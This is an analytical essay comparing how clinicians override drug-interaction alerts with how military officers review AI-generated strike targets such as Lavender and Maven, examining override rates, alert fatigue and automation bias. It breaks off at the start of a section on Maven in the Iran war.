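# Drug-warning overrides and weapon approvals compared: why human review of machine outputs fails in opposite ways

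## What are the two kinds of review, and why do they seem to contradict each other?

Hospitals and armies both use software to advise people on decisions that can injure or kill, and both rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In medicine, clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a patient while they work) issues drug-interaction alerts when two drugs ordered for the same patient may be harmful in combination. In military targeting, software combines intelligence from many sources and recommends people, buildings or vehicles to strike. The reviewers appear to behave in opposite ways. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. An Israeli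 intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for a machine's choice of targets (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). If that is right, those reviewers rejected almost none of the machine's recommendations.

The evidence for the first pattern is much stronger than for the second. Prescribing software logs alerts and responses, so researchers can count them. Outsiders know about target review mostly from testimony, journalism and whatever armies and their suppliers choose to publish. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers in the +972 article were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. The Israeli army denies central parts of those accounts.

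### One drug order

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordering system at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, using data from 2009 to 2011. When a doctor orders simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, for a patient already taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, the software checks simvastatin against the patient's active medication list using about 5,000 interaction rules. This pair set off many of the alerts in the sample. The rules came from commercial databases, and the hospital group's own committee reviewed them. If a rule matches, an alert appears that names the type of interaction, often recommends an action, such as avoiding the combination, and links to a longer reference entry.

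The doctor's options depend on how the system grades the interaction. A Level 1 alert signals a life-threatening combination, and the doctor must discontinue the interacting drug before going further. A Level 3 alert concerns a less serious interaction and does not interrupt the work. A Level 2 alert covers interactions likely to cause serious injury, and the doctor can either cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor must pick a reason: they will monitor the patient as recommended, they will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other", with space to explain. The system also lets the doctor order follow-up laboratory tests before the prescription goes ahead.

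*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, defines accepting an alert as changing or cancelling the order so that the alert no longer applies, and overriding it as continuing with the order unchanged. If a doctor keeps the order but books the blood test that the alert recommended, the log records an override even though the doctor took the warning seriously. A recorded reason doesn't prove that anyone weighed the risk, either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, reports that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. Free-text explanations were rare, and 68% of them were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

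### One target

The fullest official description of target review comes from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026). In this account, a tool named Habsora ("the gospel" in Hebrew) combines separate datasets and suggests that an intelligence analyst look more closely at physical objects, such as buildings, that may have a link to an armed group. A second tool, Lavender, cross-references existing intelligence about people. The analyst then examines the basis for the suggestion, consults other relevant sources, and determines whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a military target. An authorized intelligence officer must approve that finding. A separate operational commander decides whether to strike, with legal, operational and humanitarian advice. Each strike also requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

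The officers who spoke to +972 described a much thinner review. According to the passage that Longreads reprinted, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war in Gaza for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to check that the target was male. That would be nominal approval, meaning consent given without an examination that could have led to refusal. The IDF told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to conduct independent examinations, and that Lavender is a database, not a list of people eligible for attack. The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is and what the rules were. They need not conflict about what officers did, since officers under pressure can skip an examination that the rules require. The IDF's account is therefore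 good evidence of the intended procedure but weak evidence of how long anyone spent on it.

American practice has a similar outline. Defense One (2026), drawing on a description by the journalist Shashank Joshi, lists six stages. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders to units. The Maven Smart System, a platform built around software from Palantir, compresses parts of this sequence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how an operator uses it. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow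 box around each. The operator validates the label and selects a target, and the software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The number of people between the yellow box and the strike varies. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. That could be true of a long chain of review or a very short one. CSIS cites an assessment in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 soldiers matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq War. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with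 Palantir in 2026 that the company can automate parts of the process to the point where a person approves a target and the software completes the connection from sensor to weapon.

Any claim about how often humans reject a machine's outputs has to account for the number of review stages. If an analyst deletes a mistaken label on Monday, the commander who reviews the list on Tuesday never sees it. If the commander then approves everything, the analyst might have deleted many labels or none, and the statement that "humans approved the targets" would be true either way.

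### Approving a recommendation and supervising a weapon

In all the procedures so far, nothing happens to the target until a person approves it. Writers on military technology call this person a human in the loop, someone whose consent the system needs before each action. A human on the loop watches a system act and can intervene, but the system does not wait for consent. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, roughly matches the first arrangement to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" weapons. American policy permits both. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive governing such weapons does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement.

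Supervised weapons are decades old. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot air defense system and Harpy-class loitering munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. A single weapon can also work either way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Patriot and Aegis. In Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the system identifies and prioritizes threats, and a soldier has to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the set parameters unless a soldier stops it.

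Much of the evidence about machine-generated targets concerns people approving recommendations, and very little concerns people watching a weapon that is already acting. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. Intelligence units used software to rank people and buildings by their likely affiliation with militant groups, and officers signed off on the strikes. An officer with a target list is therefore in a similar position to a doctor with a drug warning, since both review a machine's output and make a decision before anything irreversible happens.

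The word "override" can still mislead, because in medicine it means going ahead with a drug order despite a warning, while in weapon review it usually means stopping an action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), refers to supervised weapons that let operators "override operation of the weapon system", meaning intervene against it. In both cases the person goes against the machine, but a hospital with a 90% override rate lets through nearly every order that sets off a warning, while an air defense battery with a 90% override rate would hardly ever fire. Using "rejection" for declining a target or action that a machine has recommended avoids this confusion and leaves "override" to medicine.

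### Four outcomes

Each field has its own name for the failure that concerns its researchers. In work on drug warnings, the name is alert fatigue, a decline in attention or response to warnings, attributed to their number or irrelevance. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, describes busy clinicians who become desensitized and miss critical alerts along with trivial ones. Because the definition includes a cause, a count of overrides cannot establish that alert fatigue has occurred. Researchers have rarely said what evidence would establish it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews.

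Writers on weapons worry more about automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that people may do this even when other evidence contradicts the machine, and that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong direction from the machine. They cite some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the system was only in semiautomatic mode and a soldier confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had misidentified. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A doctor would make this error by taking the absence of an alert as proof that two drugs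 are safe together when the database lacks a rule for them.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means discounting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Alert fatigue has similar results, but a tired clinician who clicks past a warning without reading it has formed no opinion of the software.

These failures are easier to compare if we separate whether the machine was right from whether the person accepted its output.

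| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The human follows it | A doctor cancels a harmful combination. An officer approves a correctly identified target. | A doctor withholds a drug that the patient could have taken safely. An officer approves a strike on a misidentified civilian: the main fear in weapon review. |
| The human does not follow it | A doctor proceeds with a combination that injures the patient: the main fear in medicine. An officer rejects a correctly identified target. | A doctor proceeds past an irrelevant warning. An officer rejects a misidentified person. |

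Errors of omission and commission both belong in the upper right cell, if we count a machine's silence as an output that a person can follow. The lower left cell includes justified overrides as well as mistakes, a distinction the table doesn't show. A doctor can be right to proceed despite a true warning, because the patient needs both drugs and the doctor will monitor the risk. A commander can also be right to refuse approval when the identification is correct, because too many civilians live in the building.

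Going against a correct machine can also kill people in war. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They treat the case as an example of bias against automation. But they also write that the crew, under extreme stress, did not seem to recognize the information on their displays, which sounds closer to misreading a machine than distrusting it.

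The table also shows why the two headline patterns need not contradict each other. An override rate measures how often people land in the bottom row, but not which column they were in. Suppose software issues 100 alerts, of which 20 matter, and clinicians override 80. They may have dismissed exactly the 80 irrelevant alerts, which would be flawless work, or they may have dismissed 65 irrelevant alerts and 15 that mattered. The override rate is 80% either way. The share of a system's warnings or identifications that are correct is its positive predictive value, which is 20% in this example. If a targeting system has a value of 90%, a perfect reviewer would reject ten of every 100 identifications, and a reviewer who rejected none would let ten mistakes through. Calibrated review, in which people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones at rates suited to the harm each kind of error does,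 can therefore produce a very high rate of refusal in one place and a low one in another.

Medical researchers have begun to sort overrides into the columns. Slight and colleagues had experts grade 496 overrides from the clinicians who overrode most often, and the experts judged 338 appropriate. The evidence on targets is only suggestive. +972 Magazine reports that officers approved strikes in 20 seconds while knowing that Lavender misidentified people. If so, some of those approvals were of misidentified people and belong in the upper right cell, but the testimony doesn't show how many.

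## How often do clinicians override drug warnings, and is fatigue the reason?

Clinicians override an estimated 80% of drug-interaction alerts on average, but the rate varies widely among hospitals and clinics. A November 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan and colleagues gathered 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, put the average at 90% (interval 85% to 95%). The two intervals barely overlap, so the average depends heavily on which studies are included.

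The 2024 analysis estimated that 100% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce (I² = 100%). The interval of 85% to 95% therefore expresses uncertainty about the average override rate and does not predict the rate at any particular hospital.

### What the logs count

Researchers usually calculate an override rate from a prescribing system's log by dividing the number of overrides by the number of alerts. The result depends on which alerts the hospital shows. Slight and colleagues found a rate of 60.2% in the Boston practices, where the hospital group had repeatedly revised its rules to remove false alarms. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found a higher rate at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, though they counted only alerts for interactions that the hospital's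 own experts had classed as "very severe". Prescribers had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override one of these alerts. The system issued fewer than one such alert per hundred prescriptions, but prescribers still overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 that appeared over two years.

Override rates in Saudi Arabia are even higher. Physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). At the two Riyadh hospitals studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 97.3% of 318,809 alerts were overridden.

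A single badly designed rule can account for many of a hospital's overrides. Half of the alerts in Leuven concerned patients with orders for two different anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Taking both at once can cause dangerous bleeding. But the software looked for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of the new order, so it also issued an alert when a doctor stopped one anticoagulant and started another. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of these alerts, most often explaining that the patient was not taking the two drugs together. The rule doesn't explain the whole override rate, because prescribers in Leuven also overrode about 84% of the other alerts.

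Repeated alerts also inflate the override count. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. For a typical clinician, almost a third of drug alerts were repeats of alerts the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. If the clinician overrode the first alert, the chance of overriding a later repeat was 99.9%. A doctor who decides once that a patient can safely take two drugs together, and then renews the prescription every few months, may add four or five overrides to the log for that one decision.

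### How reviewers judge an override

A doctor can be right to override a warning, so many researchers also ask how many overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, describes the usual procedure. A team of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines, earlier publications and its own clinical experience. Reviewers then check the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart. Reviewers within a team agreed closely (kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But across the studies, the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged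 inappropriate.

High agreement within a team means that two people applied the same criteria in the same way. Another team might have written different criteria, and these differences probably account for much of the spread. Two of the studies in the 2020 review covered the same three years, shared authors, and both reported that 60% of interaction alerts were overridden. In one of them, Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other, which the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarizes, covered 157,483 alerts of several kinds. Its reviewers found 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, but according to the 2020 review the figure for interactions was only 12%. The first study sampled the heaviest overriders, who might be expected to do worse than average, yet its reviewers judged a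 much larger share of interaction overrides appropriate. The doctors' conduct alone seems unlikely to explain that gap.

Studies use different criteria to judge overrides. In Boston, an expert panel looked first at the drugs, and classed an override as inappropriate if the combination carried one of a list of serious dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure when a patient takes sildenafil with tamsulosin, a drug for prostate symptoms. In Leuven, hospital pharmacists reviewed overridden alerts daily and decided whether to contact the doctor. They did so for 453 of 14,320 overrides, or 3.2%, the lowest figure in O'Sullivan and colleagues' range. This test is more lenient, because a pharmacist has no reason to intervene over an interaction that has already ended or that a doctor is already monitoring. The pharmacists were also short of time, since half of one full-time post covered the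 whole checking service.

In Riyadh, two reviewers judged separately whether each alert had fired according to its own rule and whether the doctor was right to override it. Of the 37 interaction alerts in their sample, 35 had fired correctly and 31 of the overrides were appropriate. So in at least 29 cases, the alert fired correctly and the doctor was still right to override it. The sample is small, though, and the true rate of appropriate overrides could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 92%.

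| Study | Interaction alerts counted | Override rate | How reviewers judged overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 24,849 in Boston primary care | 60.2% | Expert panel assessed the danger of each combination, in 496 overrides by the heaviest overriders | 68.2% appropriate |
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | 38,409 "very severe" alerts in a Belgian hospital | 88.2% | Pharmacists decided whether to contact the doctor, in 14,320 overrides | 96.8% needed no action |
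| *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* | 318,809 in two Saudi hospitals | 97.3% | Two reviewers read the patient's record, for 37 overrides | 31 of 37 appropriate |

An appropriate override can also become a mistake if the doctor doesn't follow through. Many doctors justify an override by promising to monitor the patient. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 such promises, all from overrides the panel had judged appropriate, and looked for the relevant test within a set period, which ranged from three days for methotrexate to 12 weeks for some other tests. Doctors had done the monitoring in only 43 cases, or 35.5%. Across all 338 appropriate overrides, the doctor had carried out the intended action in 214. Appropriate overrides therefore made up 68% of the sample, but those that were also followed through made up only 43%.

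A missing reason can be just as misleading. In 80 of the Boston overrides, the doctor chose "other" and left the explanation blank. An evaluator with only the log might conclude that nobody had thought about the risk. The chart reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, and in 47 cases the patient had already been prescribed both drugs together.

### Do the alerts protect patients?

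Judging whether a decision was appropriate does not show whether the alerts prevent injuries. Few researchers have tried to find out, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected assessed clinical outcomes.

Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, that compared patients whose clinicians had interaction-checking software with patients whose clinicians did not. The studies included 43,413 patients in all. The alerts had a modest effect on what clinicians prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). They did not significantly reduce adverse interactions (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), and the data fit anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise. Mortality was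 0.14% with the software and 0.07% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies therefore leave open whether the alerts prevent harm, which is surprising for software that hospitals have installed almost everywhere.

A large Australian study supports the same conclusion. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues followed five hospitals as they introduced electronic medical records, only two of which switched on interaction alerts. Comparing them with the other three helps separate the effect of the alerts from that of the electronic records, which can change prescribing by themselves, for instance by making orders legible. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from the six months before and the six months after the change. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which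 200, or 0.5%, harmed the patient. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of harm or to the rate of clinically relevant interactions. The second result is more informative, because harm was so rare that even a useful alert might have had no visible effect on it, whereas 48% of patients had a clinically relevant interaction, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The most favorable evidence comes from *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). But the review covers every kind of prescribing alert, including warnings about doses, allergies and laboratory results. Interaction alerts did worse than most, improving prescribing in only five of the ten studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect. Randomized trials found improvement less often (8 of 13) than studies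 that followed prescribing over time without randomization (50 of 56), and only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. These counts also don't show how large the improvements were.

The two reviews disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly measure different things. "Better prescribing" usually means that doctors ordered fewer of the drug combinations that the alert warned about. This helps patients only if those combinations would have caused harm and whatever the doctors prescribed instead was safer. One randomized trial in the 2025 review tested an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin, an anticoagulant, together with a common antibiotic. The alert changed prescribing as intended, but it also delayed treatment for some patients who needed the antibiotic and led doctors to stop warfarin inadvertently in others, and the investigators ended the trial early.

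Far more studies measure prescribing than measure harm to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, which covers primary and long-term care, lists only five studies whose primary outcome was harm to patients. The 2025 review reports some benefit to patients in seven of the ten or eleven studies that looked for it (the review gives both totals). In one of the seven, a randomized trial of interaction alerts, patients spent less time in intensive care. Holbrook and colleagues also found a shorter hospital stay in one of their studies, but the difference was three hours, which they call possibly irrelevant.

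None of these trials shows what would happen if clinicians took the alerts more seriously. The investigators compared having the software with not having it, and in most hospitals that have it, doctors override most of its alerts. The alerts may fail because doctors ignore good warnings or because few of the warnings are good. The best evidence for the first explanation comes from five studies in the 2020 review that looked for injuries after inappropriate overrides. The review lists all five as finding more adverse drug events. The studies covered several kinds of alert and were not randomized, so the patients whose alerts were overridden may have been sicker. Still, they suggest that at least some patients would have been better off if their doctors had heeded the alerts.

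### Desensitization, overload and good reasons

Many writers treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue, and some include it in the definition. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 narrative review, counts elevated override rates as one dimension of alert fatigue. Under that definition, fatigue cannot explain why doctors override so many warnings, because overriding is part of fatigue. Ray and colleagues found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews, and that one used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

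Ancker and colleagues did more to make the idea testable by separating two mechanisms that people often confuse. In desensitization, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. In cognitive overload, they face too much information at once and can't pick out what matters. The obvious alternative to both is reasoned dismissal, in which the doctor understands the warning and concludes that it doesn't matter for this patient.

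These explanations predict different patterns. Desensitized clinicians would respond well to a new alert at first and worse as the months pass. Overloaded clinicians would respond worse when they receive many alerts or treat complicated patients, even if an alert is new. Clinicians who dismiss alerts for good reasons would respond based on what the alert is about and keep responding to the useful ones.

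Ancker and colleagues tested desensitization on six newly introduced reminders, which prompt clinicians to do something, such as offer a vaccine or order a screening test, rather than warn them about a prescription. For five of the six, responses did not peak early and then decline. The exception was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and the researchers suspect that patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. They cite a study by Embi and Leonard that did find a decline. In that study, doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. But recruiting for a trial is optional and ignoring the alerts puts nobody at risk, so the result may not carry over to drug warnings.

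The New York data fit the overload explanation better. A clinician's likelihood of accepting reminders dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also dropped by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, which suggests that being busy in general didn't matter, although yearly totals are a crude measure of how rushed a clinician is at a given moment.

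Overload is only one possible explanation for this result. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a sign that a reminder carried little information, because they couldn't examine more than a million alerts by hand. The result therefore fits clinicians reasonably dismissing useless reminders as well as it fits overload. Accepting few reminders might also lead to more reminders and more repeats, because a reminder that nobody acts on may come up again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, which goes against a simple overload explanation. The researchers suspect that this was due to something they hadn't measured, such as patients taking many drugs.

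The study could settle very little about drug alerts, the subject of most of the debate, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. The researchers call this a floor effect, since a rate so close to zero has almost no room to fall when the number of alerts rises. The network had also been using its record system since 2003, seven years before the data begin. If clinicians did become desensitized to drug warnings, it may have happened long before the study period.

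The rest of the evidence on overload is mixed. Miller and colleagues' study of warfarin interactions, as described by Ancker and colleagues, found that inappropriate overrides were associated only with the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence than most because it concerns inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each extra message per week reduced the odds of clinicians remembering the content by 41%. But an influential 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, and a later study also found none.

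At a children's hospital that retired irrelevant interaction alerts, the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists may have had more attention to spare for the remaining alerts, but the rate could have fallen by this much even if their behavior hadn't changed. If they override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they would have overridden, they still override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

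### Selective, but not reliably right

Ray and colleagues suggest another way to tell fatigue from judgment, which is to compare override rates between kinds of alert. Clinicians who have stopped paying attention should override every kind at similarly high rates, so if the rates differ, clinicians must be making some distinction, even if they draw it badly. In Leuven, override rates ran from 43.4% to 94.5% among the drug pairs that set off more than 100 alerts. Doctors there also gave sensible reasons for overriding. In a survey by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, 37.6% said they mainly overrode alerts because the interaction was not clinically relevant, and 35.3% because it was no longer present. About 88% rated the system at least moderately useful, and almost half said they had changed a prescription because of an alert in the previous three months. Only about one physician in ten answered,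 and they may have been the ones who paid more attention to the alerts.

Although the Leuven doctors were selective, they overrode alerts about some drug combinations fairly often and made a fair number of doubtful decisions in doing so. They overrode 92.4% of alerts about combining drugs that a particular liver enzyme breaks down with drugs that speed up the enzyme and so weaken the treatment. When pharmacists checked a set of these overrides, they thought that 17.8% called for a recommendation to the doctor. For overrides of alerts about combining valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, with a class of strong antibiotics, the figure was 15.9%.

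The anticoagulant alerts show how good reasons and inattention can mix. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides and found 88 in which the patient was on both drugs, so the doctors had been right to ignore the warning about 99 times in 100. When the pharmacists pointed out the 88 exceptions, the doctors accepted every recommendation, compared with only 79.2% for interactions in general. If the doctors had knowingly accepted the risk, they would surely have defended that decision at least once. It seems more likely that they had learned to expect false alarms and missed the real ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, describes how overriding becomes a habit after enough false positives, leading clinicians to overlook warnings that could have prevented harm. If that is right, reasoned dismissal and fatigue are more like stages of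 one process than competing explanations. Doctors first override alerts because they correctly judge them to be false, then keep overriding them out of habit even when the danger is real.

Alert volume also can't explain why clinicians using the same software behave differently. In the New York network, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for how complicated their patients were, although both groups accepted very few. Among the heavy overriders in Boston, reviewers judged 44% of the men's overrides inappropriate and 24% of the women's. Ancker and colleagues wonder whether nurse practitioners defer to the software because they have had less training in pharmacology. Nobody has tested that explanation, which has more to do with clinicians' knowledge than their fatigue.

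Interviews make the link between overriding alerts and fatigue look even weaker. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some described not noticing alerts at all, or dismissing them after a glance. Others read alerts carefully and found it exhausting to work out what they meant. Those doctors may be worn out by alerts and still accept them. Another participant said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians how they experience alerts as well as record what they click. Twenty volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, but they are enough to show that overriding and fatigue can each occur without the other.

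Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They would diagnose alert fatigue only where the rate of *appropriate* responses falls significantly below an earlier baseline and stays there, after allowing for other influences such as workload. This would avoid counting justified overrides as a symptom, but experts would have to grade responses repeatedly over months or years. It also requires a baseline, which a hospital that has shown the same alerts for a decade no longer has. Ray and colleagues present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also point out that if the problem is doctors misjudging how serious an interaction is, rather than fatigue, cutting the number of alerts may do little good and could remove warnings that somebody needed.

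### What follows from a high override rate

A high override rate does show that the alerts seldom change a prescription. If doctors override 97% of them, at most 3% lead to a different order, however accurate the warnings are. That is a concern if the alerts are meant to protect patients mainly by changing orders. It is also a reason to examine the rules that produce the most overrides, as the anticoagulant example suggests.

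A high override rate does not show that clinicians were wrong. AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarizes a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings, in which clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate.

We can't tell from override rates alone which of two hospitals has the bigger problem. Doctors in Leuven overrode 88.2% of alerts, and 3.2% of those overrides were judged questionable, which is about three for every 100 alerts. Doctors in Boston overrode only 60.2% of alerts, but 31.9% of those overrides were judged questionable, or about 19 for every 100 alerts. These figures don't rank the two hospitals fairly, because the studies used different standards and the Boston sample came from the heaviest overriders.

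To tell whether a high override rate reflects error, we need an independent estimate of how many warnings deserved a different response. If experts thought that 10% of alerts should have led to a changed order and doctors changed only 3%, then at least seven overrides in every 100 alerts were mistakes. Some hospitals have gathered evidence for such an estimate by grading samples of their own overrides. For target review, outsiders usually have neither the rate nor a graded sample. Even in medicine, the grading is often missing where it would be most useful. It is hard to believe that more than 99% of the drug alerts in the New York network deserved to be overridden, but nobody there checked.

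## What is known about how often weapon reviewers reject a machine's output?

The published accounts of Lavender and Maven, the two best-known targeting systems, give figures for targets generated and targets struck, but not for how many recommendations people reviewed or rejected. The belief that weapon reviewers reject almost nothing is therefore inferred from testimony about how they worked, whereas the 80% figure for drug-interaction alerts was measured.

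An army could probably measure how often its reviewers reject a machine's recommendations. When an officer approves a target on a screen, the software can log the decision, just as prescribing software logs a doctor's. Analysts would need to know how many recommendations reached each stage of review and how many were rejected there. To learn whether reviewers rejected the right ones, someone would also have to check a sample of decisions against independent evidence, as the Boston researchers did with patients' charts. Armies may hold such figures in secret. In the open literature, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited.

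That leaves a handful of cases, with uneven evidence. Investigators of the oldest case could consult data recorded aboard the ship that fired, while the most famous recent case relies on anonymous sources.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The names then went into a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which enabled the army to kill each person at home, along with their family and often some neighbors. The officers said they took about 20 seconds to approve a strike, and many checked only that the target was male. They also knew that Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases. That error rate was measured against the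 army's own loose criteria for membership, so the share of people who were not lawful targets could have been higher.

Reviews this short would help explain the size of the list. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could review 10,000 in about 56 hours, or a week or two of work, compared with 5,000 hours at half an hour each.

The officers described in the testimony checked that each target was male, so they would presumably have rejected any women. Suppose that Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of whom are misidentified, and that ten of those 100 are women. The officers would reject those ten, or 1% of the list, and approve strikes on 90 misidentified men. Because the check could lead to a refusal, the approval isn't purely nominal, but the check could catch hardly any of the errors that mattered.

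The army disputes the officers' account, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also doubt part of it. They think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their opinion deserves some weight because two of the three have written widely on military automation. But they give it in a footnote that cites only a 2024 Washington Post article by Dwoskin and includes no other figure for how long a review took. The paper's own data come from an experiment with West Point cadets, so they aren't evidence of what Israeli officers did.

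The two explanations in the footnote are also compatible. Commanders decide how confident the software must be before a person goes on the list, and officers decide how carefully to check the people on it. An army could set a threshold that lets through one wrong name in ten and also have officers spend 20 seconds checking each name.

If commanders did accept that error rate in advance, an officer who approved nearly every name might have been carrying out a policy without particularly trusting Lavender. That would not be automation bias in the usual sense, since these officers reportedly knew how inaccurate the machine was. +972 Magazine's reporting gives this reading some support. Its sources said that senior officials had loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would permit in a strike. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher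 at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that how armies use these systems depends on "human decisions".

Six people's accounts of their own conduct, partly to their own discredit, are reasonable evidence that some units reviewed some targets very quickly. The accounts don't give a rejection rate, and they are poor evidence of how common such quick reviews were. People who agree to speak to a publication critical of the war may differ from colleagues who don't, and outsiders can't check their memories against a log.

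### Maven in the Iran war

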